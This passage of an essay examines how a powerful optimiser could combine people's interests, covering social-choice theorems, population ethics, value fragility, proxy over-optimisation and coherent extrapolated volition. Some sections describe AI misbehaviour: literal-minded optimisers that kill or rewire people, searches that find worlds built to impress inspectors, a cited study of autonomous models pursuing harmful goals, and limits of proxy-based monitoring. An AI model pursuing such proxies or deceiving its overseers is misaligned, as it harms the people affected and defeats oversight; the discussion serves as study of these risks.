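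Unlike a vote-counter, an optimiser that aims at people's good can consider whether both men would really be better off if Prude read the book. Prude accepts a only to protect Lewd, and Lewd wants it only to corrupt Prude. If neither man would benefit from achieving his aim, then a is not a Pareto improvement on b, and the cycle disappears. If a really is better for both, the optimiser has to choose between their good and their freedom.

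### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved a much more encouraging theorem in 1955. It covers lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes, because most acts have uncertain results. A ranking of lotteries has "expected utility" form if we can give every outcome a score and rank lotteries by their probability-weighted average score. An even chance of a score of 10 or 0 is then as good as a guaranteed score of 5.

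Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but the philosopher John Broome later restated the theorem in terms of what is good for people, which suits the optimiser better. The premises are:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person has expected utility form.
2. The ranking by what is better overall has expected utility form too.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

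It follows that the overall score of any outcome is a weighted sum of the individual scores:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's score, w₁ is the positive weight on it, and so on for the other people. The formula omits a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

A case with two people shows where the addition comes from. A lottery has two equally likely outcomes. One gives Ana 7 and Ben 1, and the other gives Ana 3 and Ben 5. On average Ana gets 5 and Ben gets 3, so for each of them the lottery is as good as getting that amount for certain. By the third premise, the lottery and the certain outcome are also equally good overall. The overall score for the certain outcome must therefore lie halfway between the scores for the lottery's two outcomes. If this is true of all such mixtures, the overall score can only be a weighted sum.

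This is surprising because none of the premises involves adding up welfare. Someone who thought total welfare was a crude measure, and wanted only to respect unanimity and deal consistently with risk, would still end up with a weighted total.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Suppose Ana and Ben have equally strong claims to a single dose of medicine. If giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, then tossing a coin has the same average score as either, so it cannot be better. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. Defenders of the theorem can reply that unfair treatment is bad for the person who suffers it, so the scores should already include it. Premises 1 and 2 also assume that any two options can be compared in both kinds of ranking, which anyone who thinks some careers are incomparable will reject.

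The theorem does not determine the weights. An agent could give Ana and Ben equal weight, or give Ana a hundred times as much as Ben, and satisfy the premises either way. Requiring equal weights would not help without a common unit, because doubling all of Ben's scores and halving his weight leaves every ranking unchanged. The theorem still provides no way to make comparisons between people, which Arrow excluded.

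The scores may not measure amounts of good either. Suppose £100 for certain is exactly as good for Ana as an even chance of £300 or nothing. The score for £100 must then be halfway between the scores for nothing and £300. Perhaps the first £100 does Ana as much good as the next £200. Or perhaps it does her less good than the next £200, and the certain £100 is as good as the gamble only because risk is bad for her. Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that without a reason to read the scores as amounts of welfare, Harsanyi's result does not establish utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare.

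Given the weights and a common scale, the optimiser can rank everything it could do to this group of people. But the option with the highest weighted sum can still make some people worse off. In the earlier table, the agent maximising total welfare chose Q, which made Ben worse off.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's result fails when people have different beliefs as well as different values.

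Suppose Ana is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will not. They each stake £10 with a bookmaker, who charges them £1 each and gives the winner both stakes. If it rains, Ana gains £9 and Ben loses £11, and if it doesn't, the reverse happens. Ana expects to gain £7 (0.9 × £9 − 0.1 × £11), and so does Ben. Both prefer to bet, so by the Pareto condition the bet is better overall. Yet they will lose £2 between them whatever the weather. If a pound is worth the same to each of them, an agent that weights them equally must conclude that the bet is worse, whatever it thinks about the chance of rain.

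An agent that gave Ana more weight and expected rain could approve this bet, but other bets would cause the same problem. Mongin proved that when people's beliefs and values differ enough, an agent with one consistent set of probabilities and values cannot respect all their unanimous preferences unless it adopts one person's preferences as its own.

He later called agreements like Ana and Ben's "spurious unanimity", because the people involved want the same thing for incompatible reasons. At least one of Ana and Ben is badly wrong about the weather. An optimiser that aims at what is good for people and uses its own probabilities can disregard this agreement and keep Harsanyi's weighted sum, but it will then sometimes prevent people from doing what they all want.

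### Loving everyone equally

An agent that maximises a weighted sum will sacrifice Ben's interests whenever others gain enough. Someone who loves Ben would be reluctant to do that. Philosophers of religion have argued about whether even God could love everyone without having to sacrifice some people's interests for others. Many theists hold that a perfect being would love every person equally and to the greatest possible degree.

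Jeff Jordan denied this in *The Topography of Divine Love* (2012). He argued that loving someone deeply partly means adopting their interests as your own. People's interests can conflict, and nobody can fully adopt two interests that exclude each other, so not even a perfect being could love everyone as deeply as possible. God could resolve conflicts caused by scarcity by making as much of anything as people needed, so Jordan's argument depends on conflicts like the one between Ana and Ben over who is the best chess player.

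Thomas Talbott replied the following year in the same journal, *Faith and Philosophy*. He distinguishes the interests people happen to have from what is best for them. If a mother's two sons both want to win the same race, she cannot want each of them to win, but she can want what is best for both, and winning a race is unlikely to be essential to that. Talbott also thinks love ties people's interests together. If the mother loves her sons, she cannot be completely happy while either is miserable, so what is best for her includes what is good for them.

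Jordan's argument works if the deepest love has to include everything the loved person cares about. That seems too strong, since a parent who does not share a child's wish to humiliate a classmate may love the child no less. But rejecting this idea is not enough for Talbott, who also needs it to be true that what is best for one person never excludes what is best for another. As a Christian universalist, he believes that God will eventually reconcile everyone, which gives him a reason to expect this. That reason does not apply to an optimiser working with mortal people. If Ana and Ben would each find their deepest happiness in marrying Cara, the best life for one may exclude the best life for the other.

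### What most people want

Some proposals for AI would have a powerful system take its goals from humanity as a whole. In the LessWrong post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg tests them by imagining that somebody has built each one successfully. One of his imagined systems works out what billions of people want, and if one option would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, the system carries it out.

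Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. That option wins every vote, so the AI carries it out. In ordinary politics, persecuting nearly half the population would risk civil war, and a majority that hardly cared would not vote for it. Cederborg's post points out that a sufficiently powerful AI would remove this risk, and with it the majority's reason to hold back.

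The group in this case has a definite overall preference, with no cycle in the votes. The AI follows that preference correctly and does terrible harm to almost half of the people. An agent can therefore perfectly obey a group without being good for each of its members.

Counting strengths of preference would protect the 49 per cent, if the agent could compare them between people. One way is to rescale everyone's scores to have the same variance, a standard measure of spread, and then add them up. Cederborg objects to this with the example of Bob, who gives the top score to one option and the bottom score to the others. If there are a million options, Bob's scores hardly vary, so rescaling stretches them until his favourite is about 1,000 units above the rest. Someone whose scores are spread evenly has only about 3.5 units between best and worst. Bob can therefore outvote about 280 such people,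 even if his favourite is the worst option for all of them. His advantage grows with the square root of the number of options, so with around 10²¹ options he could outvote everyone alive.

This problem comes from the formula, not from weighted sums in general. Bob's strange scores are no evidence that he would benefit more than anyone else from getting his way. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how to compare benefits between people, so the agent's designer has to decide, and a formula that seems to treat everyone equally can give one person control.

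Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposes giving each person a delegate and having the delegates bargain as if a random draw from their votes would settle the outcome. The 51 per cent then have a reason to compromise, because a vote from the minority might win. But everyone also has a reason to compromise with Bill, who thinks that all other people deserve to suffer. His vote might win, so the others have to offer him something to change it, and the worse the suffering he would vote for, the more they will offer. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* notes that without the pretence of a random draw, any solid majority could again do whatever it liked to everyone else.

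A commenter on the later post doubts that anyone will build such systems, arguing that developers of powerful AI will prefer it to follow their own instructions. Cederborg replies that an instruction-following AI could be a step towards one that takes its goals from humanity, so the proposals still need testing.

Cederborg thinks an AI that was allowed to make only Pareto improvements would have no permissible options, because among billions of people, any act, or even inaction, will make things worse for someone. This is plausible if an act makes things worse for people whenever it goes against their wishes. Bill, for example, would object to any improvement in his neighbours' lives. It is much less obvious if an act makes things worse for people only when their own lives go worse, since curing a neighbour's illness need not make Bill's life any worse.

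Cederborg prefers to give each person meaningful influence over which goals the AI adopts about her. The 49 per cent could then reject the goal of hurting them. This resembles the liberal principle that Prude and Lewd may each decide what to read, so it may face the same difficulty that such protections sometimes rule out an outcome everyone involved would prefer.

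## When the choice decides who will exist

Rules for combining people's interests usually start from a fixed list of people. A powerful optimiser can't have such a list, because its choices affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that sperm and egg cells survive only briefly, and that a different pair would presumably have produced a different person. Anything that changes when people conceive, or with whom, therefore changes who exists. Serious action on climate change would do this worldwide, so it would probably replace one set of future people with another instead of making any particular future person better off.

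### Two energy policies

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are completely safe for at least two centuries. One, the Risky Policy, gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time, but may be dangerous afterwards. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people.

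If the victims' lives were well worth living despite the catastrophe, the Risky Policy was not worse for them, because under the Safe Policy they would never have existed. The two policies would have led people to marry different partners and have children at different times. Even much smaller events can affect when people have children. In 1974 a miners' strike made British television close down an hour early, and Parfit thinks this alone changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries, nobody alive would have been born under both policies.

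This is the non-identity problem, and because of it, the catastrophe does not affect how an optimiser that aims to benefit everyone ranks the two policies. To find out whether a policy makes someone better off, the optimiser must compare her life under that policy with her life under the other, and nobody in the distant future would exist under both. If causing people to exist does not benefit them, the optimiser can count only the small gain for people living sooner, so it chooses the Risky Policy. If causing people to exist does benefit them, each policy benefits the people who would live only under it, and neither is better for everyone who might live.

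Parfit uses two medical programmes, of which only one can go ahead, to test the view, held by some, that a choice cannot be wrong if we know it will be worse for nobody. The first programme would test pregnant women for a condition that gives the child a disability, and treat those who have it. The second would test women who plan to conceive for a condition that has the same effect but disappears within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. Each programme would reduce the number of children born with the disability by 1,000 a year.

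If the government cancels the first programme, 1,000 people a year will have the disability who would otherwise not have had it. If it cancels the second, nobody will be worse off in this way, because the parents of those born with the disability would have had different children if the programme had gone ahead. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. If he is right, we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Some people he knew disagreed, and he admitted that he did not yet have an adequate reply.

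Some philosophers try to keep the objection about victims by arguing that a choice can harm people without making them worse off. Another of Parfit's examples counts against this. A fourteen-year-old girl has a child and gives him a poor start in life, though she could have waited and given a later child a better one. A second girl does the same, but she knows she will soon be sterile and couldn't have a child later. The effects on the two children are the same, yet only the first girl seems open to criticism, so the objection to her choice has to mention the child she could have had instead.

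Parfit instead compares the people who would live in one outcome with the people who would live in the other. If the number of people is the same in both, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. An optimiser that followed this principle would count the catastrophe against the Risky Policy. But large policies rarely leave the number of people unchanged, and Parfit did not know what principle should apply when the number changes.

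### From an excellent world to a crowded one

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems about rankings of populations of different sizes. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives short versions of the proofs, one of which needs only four possible worlds. Suppose numbers measure how good each life is for the person who lives it. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad, a life at 100 is excellent, and lives at 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living. Let N be the number of people we add to the first world, for example 10,000.

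| World | Who lives in it | Total if N is 10,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| W2 | the same 100 people at 101, plus N people at 1 | 20,100 | 1.99 |
| W3 | 100 + N people at 2 | 20,200 | 2 |
| W4 | 100 + N people at 3 | 30,300 | 3 |

The argument moves through the worlds in order:

1. W2 is at least as good as W1. Everyone in W1 is better off in W2, and the people we add have lives worth living. The condition behind this step, dominance addition, is that such a change never makes things worse.
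2. W3 is at least as good as W2 if N is large enough. The 100 best-off people lose 99 each, and everyone else gains 1. The condition here is inequality aversion: a loss for a few people at the top is acceptable if it brings everyone to the same level and enough people at the bottom gain.
3. W4 is better than W3. The two worlds are the same size, there is perfect equality in both, and everyone in W4 is better off than everyone in W3. Egalitarian dominance requires us to prefer W4 in such a case.
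4. By transitivity, W4 is better than W1.

The last condition, quality, contradicts this result. It requires that some population of excellent lives be at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large. If W1 is such a population, it is at least as good as W4. If 100 people are too few for W1 to meet this requirement, we can start with a million and repeat the steps.

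N doesn't have to be 10,000 either. With that number, the people at the bottom gain 10,000 between them and the people at the top lose 9,900. Someone who thinks this gain is too small to justify the loss can choose a larger N, which adds people to W4. The quality condition covers populations of every size, so the contradiction remains.

No complete and transitive ranking can therefore meet all four conditions. Incomplete rankings cannot meet them either, since Thomas's proof never assumes that every pair of worlds is ranked. But a ranking that breaks one condition can be perfectly consistent, as these four are:

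| Rule | Order, best first | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | W4, W3, W2, W1 | quality |
| Highest average | W1, W4, W3, W2 | dominance addition |
| Best-off person | W2, W1, W4, W3 | inequality aversion |
| All worlds equally good | all tied | egalitarian dominance |

An optimiser could follow any of these rules without contradicting itself. The theorem shows only that no rule can respect all four convictions.

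### Giving up dominance addition

Many people would reject the first step because W2 is so unequal. But the rules that reject it tend to have strange consequences of their own. If everyone in a world were at −100, a life of terrible suffering, adding people at −90 would be an improvement under the average rule.

Another rule subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) gives an example in which this level is 10. Ten people at welfare 5 have lives worth living, but each counts as −5, for a total of −50. One person at −10 counts as −20. The rule therefore ranks adding one person with a bad life above adding ten people with lives worth living.

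Other rules limit how much value extra lives can add. Suppose we put everyone in order and count each life for 99 per cent as much as the one before. Lives at 3 then add up to at most 300, however many there are, whereas W1 scores about 6,340. Pivato's *Rank-additive Population Axiology* discusses two theories that use this strategy. Theodore Sider's, which he did not propose as a serious alternative, favours inequality because it gives the most weight to the best-off. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber's theory favours equality by giving the most weight to the worst-off. But the 10,000 people at 1 in W2 would then get almost all the weight, so W2 would score only about 100, far below W1, although everyone in W1 is better off in W2.

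Arrhenius's 1999 theorem doesn't need dominance addition. It uses a slightly stronger version of the quality condition and two further conditions in its place:

- Adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad lives.
- There is some number of people such that raising one person from a slightly bad life to one barely worth living cannot justify reducing all of them from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.

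The critical-level rule violates the first of these conditions, and a rule that ranks worlds by their worst-off person violates the second. So anyone who gives up dominance addition must also give up something else, and these two conditions are harder to reject.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

The total view, which ranks worlds by total welfare, accepts every step from W1 to W4. It therefore implies that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most moral philosophers still find it repugnant, but a minority accept it.

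They argue that almost every credible theory implies some version of the repugnant conclusion, so it is no reason to reject one theory in favour of another. A second argument comes from the theorem itself, which Thomas presents as a proof of the repugnant conclusion from the other three conditions. Someone who finds each step more convincing than the quality condition can treat it as one.

We also have reasons to distrust our reaction to W4. The phrase "barely worth living" may make us imagine misery, but by definition these lives are good for the people who live them. We also can't picture the difference between ten thousand such lives and ten billion, so we may misjudge how much they add up to. But the inequality aversion condition also relies on a judgement about huge numbers of tiny gains, and if we cannot judge these well, we should be less sure of the second step too.

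A harsher implication of the total view is that a world where some people suffer horribly can rank above W1, which has a total of 10,000. A world with 100 people at −100 and 20,001 people at 1 has a total of 10,001, so it ranks higher even though nobody in it has more than a barely good life. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) calls the general form of this the very repugnant conclusion. People who accept W4 can still reject this world if they give suffering more weight than happiness.

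Arrhenius then proves a theorem that replaces the quality condition with one only slightly stronger than rejecting the very repugnant conclusion. Thomas found a mistake in a proof of this theorem and could repair it only by weakening the result a little, though he thinks what remains is not much less repugnant. So a designer who accepts W4 still faces the same kind of conflict unless she also accepts much worse worlds or gives up another condition.

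A different reply is that no number of small gains can make up for some losses at the top. Thomas observes that inequality aversion is plausible partly because we assume that small steps connect excellent lives with poor ones. The philosopher Roger Crisp's example of Haydn and the oyster casts doubt on that assumption. A soul waiting to be born can have the composer's life or the life of an oyster that feels mild pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived. If they are right, perhaps no amount of mild pleasure can outweigh love and achievement, and no number of oyster lives could justify the loss of a life like Haydn's.

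This view runs into difficulty because real choices involve risk. If one life like Haydn's outweighs any amount of mild pleasure, then on the usual way of weighing probabilities, so does a one-in-a-billion chance of such a life. An optimiser built on this view would sacrifice any amount of mild pleasure for the slightest increase in that chance.

### Giving up transitivity

The four conditions contradict each other only if "better" is transitive. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have both suggested that it is not. If they are right, we could hold that W4 is better than W3, W3 than W2, W2 than W1, and W1 than W4. But an optimiser choosing among all four would then have no best option, because each is worse than one of the others.

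Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, considers what someone should do in such a case. If an act is right only when no alternative has a better outcome, every act is wrong. We could avoid this by saying that when there is a cycle, no act is right or wrong. But if a fifth option would give everyone a terrible life, choosing it would clearly be wrong, and this view cannot explain why.

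Perhaps we could stop ranking worlds and ask only which choices are wrong. Arrhenius shows that the problem returns even then. Suppose W1 to W4 are the only options:

1. Choosing W3 is wrong, because W4 has the same number of people and is better for all of them.
2. If choosing W3 is wrong, so is choosing W2, which has the same number of people but is less equal and has a lower average.
3. If choosing W2 is wrong, so is choosing W1, because W2 makes everyone in W1 better off and adds only lives worth living.
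4. If choosing W1 is wrong, so is choosing W4, because all the lives in W4 are barely worth living.

Every choice is therefore wrong, and the argument doesn't assume that "better" is transitive. Some people accept that in some moral dilemmas, whatever we do is wrong. Arrhenius doubts this because he thinks it should at least be logically possible to avoid acting wrongly. An optimiser told never to act wrongly could not obey in this case, even if it didn't rank worlds.

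### An AI that is unsure of its objective

Eckersley argues that these theorems are a practical problem for AI. He thinks a system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as one that advises doctors or controls a weapon, should not have an objective function in the strict sense, which ranks every pair of outcomes. Any such ranking must break at least one condition that people feel strongly about, and a system that follows the ranking exactly will break that condition whenever the two conflict. He says bureaucracies that apply rigid rules should not have such a function either.

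Many systems will never have to choose between worlds like W1 and W4. A hospital's scheduling software, for example, can probably ignore the theorem. But the optimiser acts on the largest scale, so it has to face the conflict. Learning its goals from people would not avoid the conflict either, if those people hold all four convictions.

Eckersley proposes making the system uncertain about its objective. One way is to give it an incomplete ranking. The theorem applies to incomplete rankings too, so such a ranking cannot satisfy all the conditions, but it can leave some of them unsettled without definitely breaking any. Eckersley proves that at least two must be unsettled. Suppose the ranking respected the other three conditions and left only the comparison between W1 and W4 open. By transitivity, W4 would be better than W1, so the comparison would be settled and the ranking would definitely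 break the quality condition. The same reasoning applies if we leave any other single step open.

A ranking can be consistent if it leaves open the two comparisons that dominance addition and quality would settle. For example, it could place W4 above W3 and W3 above W2, but leave W1 unranked against all three.

The system could instead assign probabilities to several complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one condition, so the conditions' probabilities of failure must add up to at least 1. With n conditions, at least one must fail with a probability of 1/n or more, which is 25 per cent for the four conditions here. A designer can spread the total more evenly across the conditions or concentrate it on one, but she can't reduce it below 1.

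Eckersley admits that it is hard to say how such a system should act. If W1 is unranked against the other worlds, W1 and W4 are both maximal, and the system still has to choose one. Choosing W4 would follow the total view, and choosing W1 would follow the average rule. The system could also swap W4 for W1 and then W1 for W2, ending up with a worse world than it started with, as Ashraf did with his hostages. Eckersley nevertheless suspects that uncertainty has advantages, and ends with two conjectures about how it relates to severe unintended consequences from AI systems.

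Later papers on AI disagree about how much incomplete rankings help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) supports them, and criticises how researchers typically collect data about human preferences, which is to make people choose between two options without letting them say the options are incomparable. This can make a fully rational person look irrational. It would also hide the gaps that Eckersley wants a system to have, because a person who could not rank W1 against W4 would have to pick one anyway.

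*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an incomplete ranking only postpones the problem. When the system acts, it must still choose one of the options that no other option beats. It can use hidden weights, in which case it has ranked the options after all. It can choose arbitrarily, but then nobody can claim that the choice reflects human values. Or it can ask a person each time, which becomes impractical when there are many decisions.

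This objection is convincing against a system that has to act alone and quickly. It is weaker when the unsettled choices are few and important, because a system that detects a gap in its ranking can stop and consult people, whereas a complete ranking has no gaps to trigger a consultation. But those people cannot satisfy all four conditions either, so to choose among the four worlds they would have to decide which condition to give up.

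## Writing down what to maximise

Even if people resolved all these conflicts and there were one correct ranking of outcomes, an optimiser could follow it only if somebody could state the ranking or how to find it. That might be impossible because human values are too hard to specify, or because no complete set of values exists.

People specifying what an optimiser should maximise may not know whether their goals are unclear or just hard to express. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes a warning from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who believed that our goals themselves are ambiguous. He thought it too comforting to say that we know what we want and just can't express it clearly. If he was right, an accurate description of our goals would be ambiguous too, and the optimiser would need more than that description before it could act.

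### A genie that does exactly as told

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, throughout the universe and for ever, whatever consistent moral principles you give it. It is powerful enough to use methods nobody expects, and it takes every instruction literally.

If you told the optimiser to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the same moment. If you told it to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If you told it to satisfy as many desires as possible, it might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground. That would be easier than building a world to suit the desires they have now, and it would remove conflicts between people, such as when two people both want to be the best chess player in town.

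Most people would reject these worlds, which suggests that they value something besides pleasure, the absence of suffering and the satisfaction of desire. We can tell that something is missing from each world, so we must have some standard that the instruction left out, and there is still something to specify. But a committed hedonist might be happy with the first world, and the example gives her no reason to change her mind.

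### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the more extreme claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail.

Human values are complex if no short description covers them, and fragile if a small error in the description would destroy most of what we value. Something can have one of these properties without the other. A telephone number is simple but fragile, because one wrong digit makes it useless, while a large library is complex but still worth having if a few books go missing.

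The philosopher Joe Carlsmith collects Yudkowsky's examples of fragility. Without boredom, we might spend eternity repeating a single excellent experience. If contact with reality did not matter, we might all live in machines that simulate a good life. If consciousness did not matter, a civilisation might flourish without anyone in it feeling anything. *In Praise of Boredom* places boredom alongside sympathy and consciousness as the values whose loss would be worst for us. It also notes that we don't want to get bored with breathing, so an optimiser told to "avoid repetition" would still have the wrong target, because it would need to know which repetitions matter.

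Yudkowsky claims that several different errors would each be enough to cause disaster, not that every error would. According to Carlsmith, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objects that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of error. Giving boredom slightly too little weight is a much smaller mistake than leaving it out.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares values with faces. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, so we could call faces fragile, as values are said to be. But a program that learns to draw faces from photographs doesn't usually leave out the nose. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected by asking to see the image that such a program would rate as most face-like.

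Drawing a typical face and finding the highest-scoring one are different tasks. A program that draws a typical face stays close to the photographs it learned from. An optimiser looks for the highest score among all possible images, including those unlike any photograph, where the program's model of a face may be badly wrong. So we can't say how fragile values are without specifying what errors the description of them contains and how hard the optimiser will search for a high score.

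### Hospitals and concerts

A small example shows how a useful target can become harmful when an optimiser pursues it harder. Suppose a town has 100 units of resources and spends a on healthcare and b on music, so a + b cannot exceed 100. The true value of its choice is √a + √b, so both goods matter equally and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The designer forgets about music and tells the optimiser to maximise √a. This is a proxy, a stated target that the optimiser pursues in place of what people value.

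| Healthcare (a) | Music (b) | Proxy (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 6 | 12 |
| 64 | 36 | 8 | 14 |
| 81 | 19 | 9 | 13.4 |
| 96 | 4 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first 28 units are idle, so the optimiser can spend them on healthcare without taking any from music, and the proxy and the true value rise together. After that, each further unit of healthcare has to come from music. The last one adds about 0.05 to the value of healthcare and subtracts 1 from the value of music. The town ends up worse off than it began, even though the proxy rose at every step.

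The town was better off than at the start for most of the process, since the true value does not fall below 12 until healthcare has about 95 units. The best division is 50 units each, worth about 14.1, so optimising for the designer's incomplete target brought the town very close to the best outcome before moving it away again.

The example assumes that a correct standard exists, so the designer's only problem is specifying it. Value in the example also isn't fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a town with no music is still worth 10. If the true value were √a × √b, it would rise from 36 to 48 and then fall to 0. Whether losing one good ruins everything therefore depends on how goods combine. Multiplication seems wrong for music but right for consciousness, since a pleasant life that nobody experiences may be worth nothing.

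Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in 2020. In their model, resources are limited, people value several features of the world, and an agent's target mentions only some of them. They found the conditions under which optimising any such incomplete target far enough makes the true value as low as you like. The town does not meet these conditions, because its value never falls below 10 however far the optimiser goes. But if the true value were log a + log b, it would fall without limit as music approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that people can do better by revising the target as they go. A designer who checked on the town when it reached 14 could add music to the instructions.

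*The Specification Trap* cites a companion paper's theorem that, once a system's training has ended, monitoring it only through a proxy cannot guarantee that it will keep pursuing the true target in new conditions. The town shows why this is plausible. An inspector who sees only √a gets a reading of 8 whether music has 36 units or none, although the true value is 14 with those units and 8 without them.

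The same paper cites 2025 tests by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in which leading AI models that could act on their own pursued harmful goals much more often than ordinary supervised tests would suggest. These results are a reason to worry about AI, but they are not direct evidence about incomplete targets, because a system may pursue the wrong goal even if its designers described the right one.

### Choosing the world that looks best

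Instead of writing the target down, people could choose their favourite from detailed descriptions of possible worlds. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argues that this would only replace one proxy with another, because the search would find whatever most impressed the people choosing.

The post distinguishes two dangers. A siren world seems irresistible but conceals terrible suffering. A marketing world need not conceal anything so bad, but it scores highest because everything in it serves to impress an inspector. Its inhabitants might announce all day that they are happy, which really happy people don't do. More careful inspection would not solve the problem, because the search would then favour worlds that passed it.

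The post's remedy is to search less hard. If we picked at random from all the worlds that seemed really great, we would probably get a good one, because worlds that deceive us perfectly should be rare. We could also consider only the results of a few realistic decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions produce about 33 million possible worlds, which is enough to include some good ones but probably too few to include a marketing world. This assumes that none of the decisions would switch on another system designed to win our approval. The post does not prove that good worlds outnumber deceptive ones.

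The owner of the ever-improving wine had to settle for "good enough" because there was no best day to open it. Here there may be a best world, but we would settle because we would be looking for it with a faulty measure. Settling is not automatically safe, because a designer who had forgotten about music could not tell which stopping point was better. If the town's optimiser stopped as soon as √a reached 8, and had taken nothing from music, the true value would be 14. If it stopped at 9.9, the true value would be only about 11.3.

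### Asking what people would want

A designer who cannot describe what is good might still be able to describe a procedure for finding it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want under better conditions. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but would not get him what he wants, which Yudkowsky calls his volition.

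In most cases, supplying one missing fact is not enough. The AI would have to work out what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more like the person he wishes he were, and had developed together with other people. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. If his real motive is hatred, and he would be horrified by the plan once the hatred faded, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

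Yudkowsky describes three ways in which the result can be doubtful:

- Spread: Fred's volition is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on choices he has not made yet.
- Muddle: his wishes contradict each other, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance: his present self would find the result hard to accept, or even to understand.

The AI would act only where many people's volitions agreed, but a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60 per cent. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop us from destroying it all. These rules would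 help protect the 49 per cent whom a majority mildly wanted to hurt, if the AI could compare the strength of different people's wishes.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, points out that people can agree on a procedure even when they disagree about the answer. Two physicists with different estimates of the electron's mass would each object to an AI that assumed the other's estimate, but both might accept one that worked out the mass from evidence. The procedure should also protect people from their own mistakes. If the ancient Greeks had set a powerful AI's goals, they might have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have been bound by that choice.

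Arbital also presents the proposal as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a very powerful AI. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Cederborg's criticism that bargaining from a random draw would give too much power to people like Bill, who want everyone else to suffer, and calls this more than enough reason not to start there.

### Would people's wishes converge?

The procedure produces an answer only if idealised people would agree. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Some of his friends would be content with an endlessly repeated experience or a life inside a simulation. If they still felt this way after ideal reflection, a future they considered wonderful might seem almost worthless to Yudkowsky.

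Similar people can also want very different things once they follow their principles to their conclusions. Classical utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering, may agree with negative utilitarians, who count only suffering, about nearly every practical question. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might empty it. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in San Francisco, which share the same stations through the city, so it doesn't matter which you take, but then end up far apart.

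Reflection would correct people's factual mistakes, because false beliefs lead to false predictions. Carlsmith doubts that anything comparable would correct their values. If Bob wants good things mainly for Bob and Sally wants them mainly for Sally, both could learn every relevant fact without changing what they want.

People can want very different things. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract puzzle. If we taught the hunter-gatherer everything the scientist knows, he might come to care about the puzzle too. But it would then be unclear whether the AI had discovered what he wanted all along or had turned him into someone else.

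Even one person's reflection may have no single result. Fred might reach different conclusions if he heard the same arguments in a different order or in a different mood. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible futures of Fred would probably design different AIs. With more computing power, the AI could work out where each of these futures leads, but not which of them is what Fred "really" wants. If there is no fact about that, part of what the AI is meant to maximise is undefined.

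Yudkowsky says that if the results are too chaotic, the AI must not guess, but should leave the problem alone, call a programmer, or shut down safely. Arbital similarly suggests that the AI should act where people agree and leave other matters to them. For example, nearly everyone would agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, even if they would never agree about pizza toppings. If the procedure found no agreement even about paperclips, it would be sensible to conclude that someone had designed it badly.

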